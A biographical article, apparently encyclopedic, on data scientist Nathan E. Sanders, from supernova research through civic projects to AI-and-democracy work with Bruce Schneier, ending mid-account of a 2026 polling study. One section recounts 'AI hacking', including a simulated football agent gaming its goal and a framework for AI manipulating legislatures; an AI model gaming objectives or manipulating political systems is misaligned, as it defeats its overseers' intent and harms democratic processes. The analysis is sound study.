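# Nathan E. Sanders: from supernova research to work on AI and democracy

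## Training in astronomy and the supernova research, to 2014

Nathan E. Sanders is a data scientist, trained as an astronomer, who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes democratic institutions. Sanders writes most of this work with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, including the book *Rewiring Democracy* (MIT Press, 2025) and a run of columns in the *Guardian*. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society, lists the columns up to September 2026. The two write for both general readers and specialists, and make proposals on topics such as AI in election campaigns, AI-drafted laws and publicly owned AI. Sanders came to these subjects through statistics, and the early work was on exploding stars.

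Sanders studied physics and astrophysics at Michigan State University and then earned a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics at Harvard, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *Nathan Sanders*. The thesis, *Core-collapse Supernova Progenitors in the Era of Untargeted Transient Searches*, is dated June 2014. A core-collapse supernova occurs when the core of a star of more than about eight solar masses collapses and the star explodes. These explosions supply much of the universe's carbon and oxygen, and they are the likely origin of black holes with the mass of a star. The progenitor is the star that exploded, and Sanders wanted to know which kinds of progenitor produce which kinds of explosion.

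The thesis includes studies of extreme individual explosions and the galaxies around them. Another project develops a more efficient way to estimate a distant galaxy's metallicity, its share of elements heavier than helium, from brightness measurements. The main statistical project is a Bayesian model that interprets more than 20,000 telescope images at once. Sanders kept using Bayesian inference after moving to the film company Legendary Pictures.

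### A biased and incomplete record

For decades, astronomers found most supernovae by repeatedly photographing a chosen list of galaxies. These lists favoured large, bright galaxies, which tend to be rich in heavy elements, so the samples included too many progenitor stars rich in those elements. Researchers added a second bias by studying in detail the supernovae with the most and cleanest observations, which are often the brighter ones.

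From 2010, Pan-STARRS1, a 1.8-metre telescope on Haleakala in Hawaii, photographed whole patches of sky, regardless of which galaxies lay in them. Its Medium Deep Survey covered ten fields and returned to each about every three days in each filter. In March 2013, *Pan-STARRS telescope finds a “lost” supernova*, in Astronomy magazine, described one of its strange finds, PS1-12sk, which looked like the explosion of a young massive star but sat in an old galaxy, of a kind where star formation has nearly ceased. The magazine quoted Sanders calling it "one of a kind".

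A survey like this finds far more supernovae than astronomers can follow up individually, and it records many of them poorly. This is a particular problem for Type IIP, the most common core-collapse supernovae. (The II means that the spectrum shows hydrogen, and the P stands for plateau.) Their light curve, the record of brightness over time, rises within days, stays nearly level for about 100 days while the expanding hydrogen cools and its electrons rejoin their nuclei, and then drops. The length and height of the plateau give information about the star's mass and the energy of the explosion. But each survey field could be observed for at most about 160 days a season before the sun got in the way, so many plateaus began or ended when the telescope could not observe them.

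In *Towards Characterization of the Type IIP Supernova Progenitor Population* (2014), Sanders, Soderberg and colleagues assembled four years of these records. They labelled 67 of 112 Type II supernovae as Type IIP by inspection, and a classifier trained on the clear cases added nine doubtful ones. Only 29 of these 76 had light curves good enough to measure the plateau's length to within 15 days.

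### Five segments and three levels

In *Unsupervised Transient Light Curve Analysis via Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, Sanders, Betancourt and Soderberg (2014) fitted all 76 together rather than dropping the other 47. Michael Betancourt was a statistician at the University of Warwick, and Alicia Soderberg was an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, where Sanders also worked.

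Their model starts from a shape for one supernova's light curve in one colour filter, with five segments joined end to end:

1. a fast rise after the explosion, in which brightness grows as a power of the time elapsed;
2. a slower exponential rise to the peak;
3. a slow exponential decline, which together with the slow rise makes up the plateau;
4. a steep exponential drop as the plateau ends;
5. a final exponential fade, powered by radioactive cobalt decaying to iron.

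In the third segment, for instance, the brightness *s* days after the peak is

L(s) = L_peak × exp(−β₂ s).

A β₂ of 0.01 means the supernova fades by about 1% a day, or roughly one magnitude in 100 days. (The magnitude is astronomers' logarithmic unit of brightness, and one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5.) Each segment must start where the previous one stopped, so the peak brightness fixes the height of every joint. Each filter needs 12 numbers: four durations, five rates, the peak, a background level and an allowance for extra scatter. With five filters and one explosion date, a single supernova needs 61 numbers.

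That is far too many unknowns to estimate for a star that the telescope observed only at the end. The team therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each individual case and the population it belongs to at the same time. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, which the data then narrow. Researchers normally have to choose the prior for every supernova. Here the team chose loose priors only for the top level of the model and got the rest by fitting the model to the data.

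The model has three levels for the plateau's rate of decline, for example. The top level is one value for Type IIP supernovae as a whole. The middle level has five values, one per filter, which scatter around the top value. At the bottom level, each supernova's own rate in each filter scatters around the value for that filter. The fit estimates the width of the scatter at each step along with everything else. The explosion date has only two levels, with separate distributions for stars that exploded during an observing season and those that exploded between seasons.

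This arrangement produces partial pooling: well-measured cases inform the estimates for poorly measured ones in the same population. The simplest textbook version shows the arithmetic. If a population has mean μ and standard deviation τ, and an object's own data give a value y with uncertainty σ, the best estimate for that object is

(y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²),

an average that weights each ingredient by its precision. Suppose that plateaus last 90 days on average with a spread of 14. A supernova whose own data point to 120 days, give or take 30, then comes out at about 95. If its data point to 120 days give or take 3, it comes out at about 119.

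In the supernova model, μ and τ are also unknown and the curves are nonlinear, so no simple formula gives the answer. The team used Stan, a program that draws thousands of complete sets of parameter values, drawing the more probable sets more often. Its method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the current set of values as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape of probability, and uses the slope to make long moves between plausible sets. This is harder in a hierarchical model because, when the scatter between supernovae is small, the individual values must lie close to the mean, and the ball has to pass through a narrow funnel. The team eased the problem by writing each value as θ = μ + τz and sampling the standardised offset z instead of θ.

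The full fit used 18,837 observations to estimate 9,176 parameters. Only 5,056 of the observations were clear detections, but the others helped because an image that doesn't show the supernova limits how early the explosion can have happened. The team ran 32 independent chains of samples for three days each on a Harvard computing cluster.

Three days of sampling was not enough for every parameter. Statisticians check such runs with R-hat, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within each one and approaches 1 when the chains agree. A common ceiling at the time was 1.1. R-hat was 1.14 for the decline rate of one well-observed supernova, which the team accepted, but 1.77 for the top-level parameter governing decline rates. Sanders and colleagues acknowledged that this top-level parameter had apparently not converged and that further sampling would take too much computing time.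 They also warned that the sampler could have become stuck and missed the tails of the distribution.

Pooling can still narrow the estimates for a single supernova, as PS1-10zu shows. It exploded between observing seasons, and the telescope first recorded it a few weeks before the end of its plateau. A fit to this object alone allows a wide range of explosion dates and plateau lengths, which largely reflects the team's priors. The joint fit draws a typical plateau length from the other supernovae, and counting back from the observed drop in brightness gives a much narrower range of explosion dates. The two fits are indistinguishable over the later weeks, where good measurements exist.

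Pooling can also change how one interprets a measurement. For PS1-12bku, a single uncertain point about 80 days in could belong either to the plateau or to the drop after it. The separate fit favoured the drop, but the joint fit favoured the plateau because that made the plateau's length more like the others. Sanders and colleagues considered the joint fit's answer better justified. It is for a typical supernova, but it would be wrong for a truly odd one, and the light curve alone was not enough to tell which kind PS1-12bku was.

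The joint fit put the individual plateau lengths at 90 days with a standard deviation of 6, compared with 92 and 14 for the separate fits. Pooling itself draws the estimates together, so this narrow spread does not show that the stars are nearly alike. The median estimate of the standard deviation for the underlying population was 33 days. The team also estimated a 60% probability that at least a tenth of all Type IIP supernovae have plateaus longer than 112 days, above the fitted value for any object in the sample. A plain catalogue cannot yield such an estimate, because surveys with short seasons tend to miss those events. The result is decent evidence that surveys undercount long plateaus, but the 60% figure deserves little weight because it depends on the upper levels of the model and on the tails, where the sampling was weakest.

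### What the 76 supernovae showed

The companion paper uses separate fits to each light curve, so the convergence problem does not affect its findings, one of which concerns how supernovae are classified. Since 1979 many astronomers had recognised a class called Type IIL, for "linear", whose light fades quickly and steadily with no long plateau. Sanders and colleagues looked for a distinct group of fast decliners among their well-measured supernovae, but found that the decline rates formed a single continuous range, spanning a factor of about 20.

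They conceded that a sample this size could miss a small group in its tail, but said it should have revealed a class making up around 20% of events, as earlier authors had proposed. The sample is also open to some doubt because the team's spectroscopic follow-up favoured long plateaus, which could have reduced the share of fast decliners. However, it also favoured bright objects, which has the opposite effect.

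Within this continuous family, brighter supernovae fade faster. After a correction for dimming by dust, the correlation between peak magnitude and the logarithm of the decline rate in the red filter was −0.50, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The fitted line is

log β₂ = −13.1 − 0.47 M_peak,

where the logarithm is natural and a more negative M_peak means a brighter explosion. A supernova one magnitude brighter therefore declines about 1.6 times as fast. Type Ia supernovae, the kind that cosmologists use to measure distances, follow the opposite rule: the brighter ones fade more slowly. Sanders and colleagues took the relation, together with the missing second hump, as a sign that one property mostly controls these explosions. Their candidate was the explosion's energy, which the star's initial mass probably sets.

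A relation like this could also make Type IIP supernovae useful as distance markers. Astronomers could infer a supernova's true brightness from its decline rate, then compare that with its apparent brightness to get the distance. How well this works depends on how closely the supernovae follow the line, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Pan-STARRS1 sample had a scatter of about 0.16 magnitudes. A separate team led by J. P. Anderson had just reported both the continuous spread of decline rates and the link with brightness in a sample of similar size from older searches, which is good support for the pattern. But when Sanders and colleagues fitted their line to the Anderson team's data, the scatter was 0.3 magnitudes, nearly twice as large. They suggested that their own error estimates might be too large, or the other team's too small.

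Sanders and colleagues had less success inferring the properties of the original stars from the light curves. They compared each supernova with a published set of simulated explosions, which links plateau length and brightness to the star's initial mass and the explosion's energy. They could make a mathematically valid comparison for only eight supernovae. Sixty-seven fell outside the range of the simulations, 61 of them because they were too faint for the length of their plateaus. Even those eight typically required explosion energies at or above the top of the simulated range. The team called for new simulations covering lighter stars and more realistic stellar radii.

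Theory had predicted that stars of up to about 25 solar masses should end as Type IIP supernovae, but searches of old images for the stars that exploded had found none above about 16 solar masses. Sanders and colleagues found no shortage of heavy stars in their own estimates, but they put little weight on those estimates because the simulations behind them fitted the observations poorly. They suggested, as a partial explanation, that astronomers may be leaving the heaviest stars out of the Type IIP count by classifying bright, fast-fading explosions separately as Type IIL.

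### Astrobites and ComSciCon

As a graduate student, Sanders also helped to start two science-writing projects. One was Astrobites, a website founded in December 2010 where graduate students summarise new astronomy papers for undergraduates. *Preparing Undergraduates for Research Careers* (2012) describes the early posts as a few paragraphs on a paper's methods, results and context, and estimates that more than 150 undergraduates in the physical sciences were already reading the site daily. The work is voluntary, and each day one student drafts a summary and another edits it, as *Incorporating Current Research into Formal Higher Education Settings using Astrobites* (2017) explains.

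Astrobites grew beyond its first purpose and gained the support of the American Astronomical Society, whose meetings its writers cover. By 2019, when *Astrobites as a Community-led Model for Education, Science Communication, and Accessibility* appeared, the site recruited new authors every autumn and took guest posts from researchers, faculty and undergraduates. University teachers have also built reading assignments on it. *Improving Undergraduate Astronomy Students' Skills with Research Literature via Accessible Summaries* (2023) is about these assignments and describes an audience ranging from hobbyists to emeritus professors. Graduate students in other sciences copied the format, and their sites form a network called ScienceBites, which Sanders also co-founded.

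Many of those sister sites came out of ComSciCon, short for Communicating Science Conference, which Sanders and others launched in 2012 to train graduate students to explain research to the public. Astrobites administrators helped organise its annual national workshop, and students who attended founded sites for their own fields. ComSciCon has since become an international workshop series, and AIP lists Sanders as chair of its national leadership team.

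## Data science in industry and first civic projects, 2013 to 2021

In 2013, while still working on the thesis, Sanders joined Legendary Entertainment, the studio behind *Interstellar* and *Pacific Rim*, and helped set up its Applied Analytics division in Boston. The division advised on the creative side of Legendary's films and ran targeted marketing campaigns for them worldwide. By March 2018, Sanders was Legendary's vice president of quantitative analytics and oversaw its data science and primary research teams, according to *Data Science in Hollywood* (2018), a University of Rochester talk announcement. The work included identifying which advertisements had persuaded people to see a film and projecting trends in social media posts.

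Sanders was later chief scientist of WarnerMedia Applied Analytics and then head of data science at Montai Health, a company of the biotechnology group Flagship Pioneering. AIP gives no dates for these jobs, but it lists the Montai Health post together with the Berkman Klein fellowship, which ran from 2020 to 2021, so Sanders probably started there around then.

### Prediction and inference

Sanders explained the thinking behind this work in a *Harvard Data Science Review* article, which Saylor Academy reprints as *Prediction and Inference in Data Science*. Sanders defines predictions as the outputs a model gives for a particular set of inputs, and inferences as what one learns about the system that produced the data by systematically comparing those outputs with observations.

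The article's basic example is a linear regression, which for a film's box-office revenue might look like this:

predicted revenue = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the film, such as its budget or genre, and each β is the amount of revenue associated with one of those facts. σ measures how far off the predictions typically are. The revenue figure is the prediction, and the estimates of the β's and σ are inferences. Prediction and inference depend on each other because an analyst finds the β's by making the predictions match past films as closely as possible.

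People can still care far more about a model's predictions than its parameters, or the reverse. The developer of a streaming service may fit a model to viewing times and send its recommendations straight to users without ever looking at the parameters. An astronomer studying a supernova already has the brightness measurements and wants to use the parameters to learn about the exploded star, whose mass can't be measured directly. Sanders thought either priority could be legitimate, but that companies too often focused on predictions when they had a decision to make.

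Sanders distinguished between reasons for using a model, whereas the statistician Leo Breiman's better-known division was between kinds of model: those with an explicit, interpretable structure and algorithms that treat nature as a black box. An analyst can learn about a system from a neural network, given suitable tools for interpreting it, and can use a simple regression purely to forecast.

To show that researchers were turning towards prediction, Sanders counted words in more than 1.3 million abstracts posted to arXiv, the online archive of research preprints, between 2005 and 2018. The count covered 141 subject areas and recorded the share of abstracts in each that used "predict", "infer" or a related form. For each area Sanders then calculated

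R = (growth in use of "predict") / (growth in use of "infer")

between 2012 and 2018. An R above 1 means that prediction gained ground. In statistics as a whole R was 1.46, while yearly submissions grew about 3.5-fold. In computer science R was 1.30 and submissions tripled. Astrophysics grew by only 15% and moved towards inference, with an R of 0.83. Across the individual areas, the correlation between growth in submissions and R was 0.59, giving more weight to the larger areas.

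Sanders called the count "a blunt measurement instrument", and it has some serious problems. In machine learning, "inference" often means running a trained model on new input, which is prediction by Sanders's definition. A paper on recognising faces may be entirely about prediction without using the word, and a physicist may write that a theory "predicts" something while trying to understand how it works. The figures are good evidence that vocabulary changed in the fastest-growing fields, but weaker evidence that researchers had become less interested in learning from their models. They can't show whether universities influenced industry or the reverse.

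### Why a bad forecast can be useful

Box-office forecasts are notoriously unreliable even a few weeks before a film opens. They are worse at the "greenlighting" stage, when a studio decides whether to make the film, because it may not yet have settled the cast or the marketing. By the time forecasts improve, the studio has made most of its production decisions and can do little with an exact revenue figure.

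Sanders argued that the same model can still help because the studio can learn from it how revenue varies with things under its control. Some simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a studio has records of 400 films, half of them with a certain feature, and revenues scatter by $80 million around the model's predictions. The forecast for a new film will typically miss by about $80 million, no matter how many old films the studio adds to its records. But the estimated average difference between films with and without the feature has a standard error of only

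80 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = $8 million.

If that difference is $30 million, the studio can be fairly sure it is real. Before production, the studio might learn this way how much a leading actor's past success matters, or which genre to emphasise. Near release, it could still move advertising towards countries or age groups where awareness of the film makes the most difference.

A real difference in earnings between films may not be caused by their stars. Studios may give their biggest stars to films they already expect to do well, in which case the regression would overstate how much a star adds to a film's earnings. Sanders warned elsewhere in the article about confusing correlation with causation, yet described inferences about choices such as casting as "directly actionable", which is true only if the analyst has accounted for this bias. The example explains how inference could help a studio,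 but Sanders gave no results from actual films to show that it did.

The article's other example is advertising, where a studio wants to know how much each channel, such as television or social media, contributed to ticket sales. At the time, most Americans bought their tickets at the cinema, so studios usually couldn't connect a purchase with the advertisements the buyer had seen. Sanders had worked on this problem with Victor Lei and a third colleague, using Bayesian methods to estimate each channel's effectiveness. Analysts can't observe that effectiveness directly, just as they can't weigh the exploded star, so they have to test the model on the behaviour it predicts.

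### The rate of mass shootings

Sanders and Lei also applied Bayesian methods to a public dispute over whether "active shooter" incidents were becoming more common. The FBI had reported in 2013 that these incidents rose by 150% between 2000–2006 and 2007–2013. John Lott replied with a regression that found no significant increase. In *The Role of Prior Information in Inference on the Annualized Rates* (2018), Sanders and Lei examined how much such results depend on assumptions built into the model. Michael Betancourt, the statistician on the supernova project, commented on drafts.

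They used a list kept by the magazine *Mother Jones* of attacks in public places, which leaves out gang crime and domestic killings in private homes. The magazine lowered its threshold from four deaths to three in 2013, following a federal change, but Sanders and Lei kept it at four throughout. Their model for the yearly rate was

rate = exp(a + bx + g(x)),

where x is the number of years since 1982. The part a + bx is a steady long-run trend. The part g(x) is a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that can wander above or below the trend but tends to take similar values in neighbouring years. A timescale parameter controls how quickly it can change direction.

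Sanders and Lei ran the model with two different priors for that timescale. One favored changes over a few years, with a standard deviation of two years, and the other was nearly flat, with a standard deviation of 100 years. The data contained almost no information about which was right, and in each case the estimated timescale largely matched the prior.

This made little difference to the long-run result. The probability that the rate had risen since 1982 was 98% with one prior and 97% with the other. The average estimate was a 390% increase, or roughly a fivefold rise, with a one-standard-deviation range from 150% to about 900%. The US population grew by 40% over the same period, and the model gave a 95% probability that shootings had increased faster. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) applied a different method to the *Mother Jones*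 data and found a fourfold rise. The agreement suggests that the trend isn't an artifact of the model, but neither analysis would show whether the magazine had missed more of the older shootings.

The model's short-run results depended on the prior. It showed a dip between about 2000 and 2005 with the first prior but none with the second. The choice of prior could therefore determine whether an analyst concluded that a new law had reduced shootings. Sanders and Lei warned that a vague prior would tend to hide any quick response to policy, which they called "a recipe for inaction". But even with the first prior, the model never gave more than a 75% probability that the rate had departed from its long-run trend, which is not good evidence of a short-run change. The safest course is to report both versions, as they did.

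Sanders and Lei also tested a claim that the rate of mass shootings had tripled since 2011. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Mass shootings becoming more frequent* reported an average of 64 days between attacks in the latest three years, compared with 200 days over the previous 29. Sanders and Lei estimated only a 3% probability that the rate had tripled between 2011 and 2014, and an average increase of 27%. However, the Harvard comparison used the previous 29 years as its baseline, not the rate in 2011. If the rate had risen steadily since 1982 at the pace Sanders and Lei found, the latest three years would show about twice the average rate of the previous 29, so much of the apparent jump could come from the long-run trend.

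Sanders later returned to the subject with three criminologists. In *Estimating the Global Prevalence of Mass Public Shootings*, Duwe, Sanders and colleagues (2022) used several methods, including a hierarchical Bayesian model, to account for the difficulty of counting attacks worldwide. They estimated that 16% to 26% of the attacks from 1976 to 2012 took place in the US, four to six times its share of the world's population.

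### Sewage and public data

Much of Sanders's early civic work was local. He volunteered on the policy committee of the Mystic River Watershed Association, an environmental group near Boston, and helped prepare comments and testimony on water policy. In 2016 Governor Charlie Baker proposed that Massachusetts take over the federal permit programme for water pollution. Environmental groups replied that the state's environmental agency lacked the money to do its existing work. To show this, they needed figures on its budget, staff and enforcement, which were scattered across different sources. The proposal failed, as did a second attempt in the next legislative session.

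In *AMEND*, Sanders (2019) described a website built to make such evidence easier to find. The Archive of Massachusetts Environmental Data (AMEND) combines budgets, staff records, inspections, penalties and pollution permits in one free database. It also publishes the code behind each analysis, so an opponent can check or change the calculation. A single script updates the data, though it can fail when an agency redesigns a web page. Visitors can search the database in their browser, but they have to write queries in SQL, a database language. Sanders acknowledged that using the site for new analyses took technical skill.

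The main case study was about sewage. Many older cities carry rainwater and household waste in the same pipes, which overflow into rivers in heavy rain. Sanders told The Tufts Daily that the systems are designed to do this (*After the storm*, 2021). Sanders compared the volume of these overflows in about 30 Massachusetts watersheds with the demographics of the people living there. Watersheds with twice the proportion of non-white residents had on average 3.0 times as much overflow (90% interval 1.8 to 4.8). The average was 3.2 times as much for twice the proportion of people on low incomes, and 1.6 times as much for twice the proportion of households with limited English.

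The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show how much each characteristic matters by itself, because Sanders analysed the three separately and they tend to occur in the same places. Old cities are also likely to have both combined sewers and poorer residents. The overflow figures were from 2011, because the state had no standard reporting system.

Sanders presented the findings at a legislative briefing in June 2018 to support a bill requiring prompt public warnings of overflows and a statewide database. The state Senate passed the bill, but the House did not vote on it. Advocates submitted the analysis again in 2019, and the measure became law as Chapter 322 of the Acts of 2020. *Supporting implementation of a new state law requiring public notification* is about this law. Several river groups had lobbied for the measure, so it's hard to say how much the statistics contributed to its passage.

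Sanders also worked in the legislature as a science policy fellow in the Senate and the House. During a 2020–2021 fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center, Sanders helped create Harvard's Climate Justice Design Fellowship and began work on a website for public testimony.

### MAPLE

The website is MAPLE, the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement. (Lawfare's biography of Sanders says "Public Engagement", but the project and its partners use "Legislative".) Massachusetts legislators invite the public to comment on bills but have no legal duty to disclose the written testimony they receive, and The Living Library's *MAPLE* notes that they very rarely do. Spoken testimony was public but hard to use because the legislature published it as hours-long videos without annotations, according to the *Code for Boston Legislative Testimony Project*.

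Sanders had learned what lobbying was like as an advocate in the sewage campaign. When MAPLE launched, he told CommonWealth Beacon that it was hard to get people to take part in an "arcane process", and compared lobbying to "shadow-boxing" because some of the other side's arguments never appeared in public.

A MAPLE user finds a bill and writes testimony about it. According to NuLawLab's *The Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE)*, the site identifies the right recipients and prepares an email for the user to send them. The user can also publish the testimony on the site, where anyone can read it without an account. Volunteers moderate the site and approve organisations that want to join. Commercial services already tracked bills for professional lobbyists, but they charged for it.

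Sanders founded MAPLE with Matthew Victor, who graduated from Boston College Law School in 2022. The idea came out of a student coalition at the school. Volunteers from Code for Boston, a civic technology group, wrote most of the software over about two years. NuLawLab, a design laboratory at Northeastern University's law school, supported the project from 2022. Northeastern University School of Law's *NuLawLab Co-Launches MAPLE, A Tool to Increase Public Discourse* (2023) announced the launch in April 2023. The project is independent of the legislature and took donations through a non-profit sponsor, according to MAPLE's *Our team* page.

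MAPLE can show legislators only what people choose to publish, so it asked organisations to pledge to publish all their public testimony to the 2023–2024 legislature. The team later added bill summaries written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The Renovator's *AI Supports Legislation By the People, For the People* describes these summaries, LLM summaries of testimony for legislators, and a planned tool for transcribing hearings. Users can follow each other, but the site has no "likes" or follower counts because the founders didn't want people to compete for popularity.

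A summary of testimony shows a legislator what MAPLE's users think, but their views may differ a great deal from those of other constituents. Victor told The Renovator that legislators want to hear from the public and would welcome a more constructive way to do so. The journalist Mike Deehan was less sure at the launch, suggesting that a large body of favourable testimony might not change lawmakers' minds but could influence their constituents. Neither CommonWealth Beacon nor The Renovator gives figures for MAPLE's users or testimony, or names a bill that the site changed.

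## Research papers with Bruce Schneier, 2021 to 2026

Bruce Schneier lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School and has written more than a dozen books. More than 250,000 people read his newsletter and blog, according to the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement*. Neither Schneier nor Sanders seems to have explained in public how they came to work together. Both have been fellows at the Berkman Klein Center. The earliest joint paper listed in Schneier on Security's *Papers in the Category “AI/LLMs”* dates from October 2021.

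Sanders and Schneier told the podcast Democracy Works how they came to the subject in *How AI is changing democracy* (2026). Schneier had studied how computer systems fail and then wondered what it would mean to hack a law or a tax code. Sanders wanted to give more people a say in policymaking. Their first paper is about manipulating a legislature, and two later ones are about using AI to estimate public opinion.

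### A legislature as data

In an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier defined a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. For example, companies such as Google and Apple avoided tax by moving profits to tax havens through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, exploiting how several countries' laws interacted. He used "AI hacking" to mean AI finding ways to follow a system's rules while defeating their purpose, in law and politics as well as in software. AI systems had already done this in simple simulations. One system meant to score goals in simulated football learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in and leave the goal open.

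To find a hack, an AI system needs the rules in a form a computer can process, a goal, and feedback on its progress. Schneier expected the first AI hacks in finance, where the rules come closest to that form, and thought hacks of legislatures were a long way off. In the essay, he asked whether an AI could independently discover gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side.

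Sanders and Schneier (2021) considered what an AI would need to hack a political system in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*. They focused on featurization, which means turning a real system into numbers that a machine-learning model can use. A photograph is easy to featurize because it is already a grid of pixels, but a legislature has no such obvious form, so they proposed two ways to represent one.

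One is a network in which each node is a person or organisation, such as a senator, a lobbyist or a constituent, and each edge is a relationship between two of them. If there are n nodes and p numbers describe each relationship, the relationships fill a table A of size n × n × p. A second table, X, has size n × m and holds m facts about each node, such as party or seniority. A third table records outcomes, such as how the chamber voted on a set of bills. Suppose a network has 40 senators and 60 lobbyists, and an analyst records how often each one contacts each of the others and for how many years they have done so. A then has 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 entries, many of them zero.

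A model trained on such networks could estimate how likely a bill is to pass, whether two people are in unrecorded contact, or where an undeclared politician stands. Analysts could also examine the model to learn which features best explain votes, the kind of analysis Sanders had called inference when he wrote about film revenue. Sanders and Schneier thought this came closest to discovering gerrymandering, because a gerrymander is a recurring pattern in a network of voters and districts. But such a pattern is hard to extract from a deep neural network because its layers of weights are difficult to interpret.

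The other form is a sequence of political acts, x₀, x₁, and so on. Each x could be a row of ones and zeros showing who took part in a particular communication. The model estimates the outcome at time t from everything up to that point:

ŷₜ = f(x₀, x₁, …, xₜ).

It could estimate, for instance, the chance that a bill's sponsor will withdraw it after hearing from a particular lobbyist. It could also generate the next likely action, so someone could simulate the responses to a plan before trying it.

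Sanders and Schneier proposed only a framework. They trained no system and knew of no dataset made for these tasks. They noted that a model typically needs thousands of edges to predict missing links, and thousands of whole networks to predict an outcome for a network. The US has only one Congress and 50 state legislatures, so predicting outcomes would require records from many past sessions, when the members and parties were different. A model can sometimes learn from a subject with plenty of data and then adapt to one with little. Still, they thought the more likely threat in the near term was people using AI for narrower jobs, such as searching through leaked messages.

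Even with more data, a model could mistake correlation for cause. If lobbyists mostly call sponsors whose bills are already in trouble, their calls will predict withdrawals without causing them. Sanders and Schneier also suggested that a model could learn by trial and error in a simulation of the political system. This would let it test the effects of its actions, but the results would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

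The two authors thought AI hacking would be fundamentally bad for civilisation, and they worried about publishing a study of how it might work. They defended the decision as responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a security flaw to whoever controls the system, and argued that in a democracy the public has that control. The comparison is fair in that publishing warns the public, but a legislature is much harder to repair than software. Schneier's essay had noted that Congress left an acknowledged mistake in the 2017 tax law uncorrected for almost four years.

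Their possible defences also had drawbacks. Dividing power among more institutions limits the damage from hacking any one of them, but gives an attacker more targets. Slower lawmaking makes manipulation harder but obstructs legitimate reform. They acknowledged that the best protection might be the difficulty of politics, since capable people have failed for generations to control its outcomes reliably.

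### The polling experiment of 2023

Estimating an undeclared politician's position is much like estimating how a voter would answer a poll, and by 2023 LLMs had made the latter easy to try. Simulated polling means asking a language model how a group of people would answer a survey question. It appeals to pollsters because fewer people now answer their calls. *Using AI for Political Polling*, a 2024 essay by Berger, Schneier and colleagues, including Sanders, cites Pew Research figures showing that its phone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018.

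Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, tested the idea on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Alex Ulinich was at Mountain View High School in California. Their prompt told the model to write a letter to a newspaper from the perspective of, for example, a liberal non-white man aged between 16 and 30, and to begin the letter with a number rating his position. The team refined the wording by trial and error, partly because the model sometimes reversed the scale. They didn't compare the results with human answers while doing so, which reduced the risk of tailoring the prompt to the answers used to test it.

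The team combined five ideological groups, four age bands, two genders and two racial categories to define 80 kinds of person. They generated 100 letters from each kind on each of seven questions, for a total of 56,000 simulated answers at about $18. They estimated that a human survey of that size would cost at least 1,000 times as much. They compared the simulated answers with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey of about 60,000 American adults. To make the test harder, they picked questions on which demographic characteristics mattered a good deal and ideology relatively little.

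The table compares the average answers of the five ideological groups for six of the questions. The error is the average percentage difference between the simulated and human figures.

| Question | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all abortions | 98% | 6% |
| Approve of the Supreme Court | 97% | about 10% or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 93% | 38% |
| Improve background checks for gun buyers under 21 | 91% | 29% |
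| Produce more fossil fuel | 86% | 23% |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 67% | 31% |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on only five points, and a correlation can be high when the model puts the groups in the right order but gets their actual opinions wrong. This happened with the police question, where GPT-3.5 greatly exaggerated how unsafe liberals felt. On guns and drug imports, its answers split abruptly between liberals and conservatives, while the human answers changed gradually.

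The model did worse on age, race and gender. Older people in the CES felt much safer around the police, and younger people were more opposed to fossil fuel production, but GPT-3.5 missed both patterns. It also missed women's greater opposition to drug imports and predicted a far larger gender gap on abortion than the survey found. It correctly predicted the small racial difference on policing. Sanders and colleagues argued that predicting ideological differences might be enough for many uses, since ideology explains most of the disagreement on these issues. Predicting only those differences would not help a campaign that wanted to know how young and old conservatives differed.

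The seventh question was whether the US should stay out of the war in Ukraine. CES respondents, who answered in autumn 2022, widely supported American involvement, with little difference between liberals and conservatives. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion. The model predicted less support overall and strong opposition from the very liberal, and the letters it generated for simulated liberals cited the cost of war and the need to focus on problems at home. It had extended an older pattern of anti-war opinion to the new war.

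Two later accounts of the results differ slightly from the 2023 paper. Berger and colleagues wrote that the simulated answers had been similar to human ones across age and gender, but did not mention the trends the model missed. In Marketplace's *Polling response rates are dropping. AI chatbots could be the solution* (2024), Schneier said the model had given the traditional conservative view of Russia and missed a newer, more accepting one. In the 2023 paper, the model's clearest error was among very liberal respondents.

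As a remedy, Berger and colleagues proposed letting the model read the news before answering, from outlets the simulated person would probably follow. They also wanted pollsters to combine AI with human surveys, and to question real people whenever the model was unsure. They predicted that AI would often anticipate public opinion at least as well as a political expert, but the 2023 experiment had included no experts. Some support comes from a study of a related task, cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), in which LLMs predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. Schneier told Marketplace that people had so far reacted to AI polling with "universal horror", partly, he thought, because they didn't know how much modelling pollsters already do.

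### One person at a time, or the whole group

Sanders and Schneier returned to polling with Eric Gong of Harvard College, who had also co-written the 2024 essay. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), the three took 84 questions from the 2022 CES and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. They tried two methods on each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fast OpenAI model.

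In the first method, also used in 2023, the model answers as a randomly chosen member of the group. The team made each request 20 times and counted the answers. In the second method, the model estimates in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

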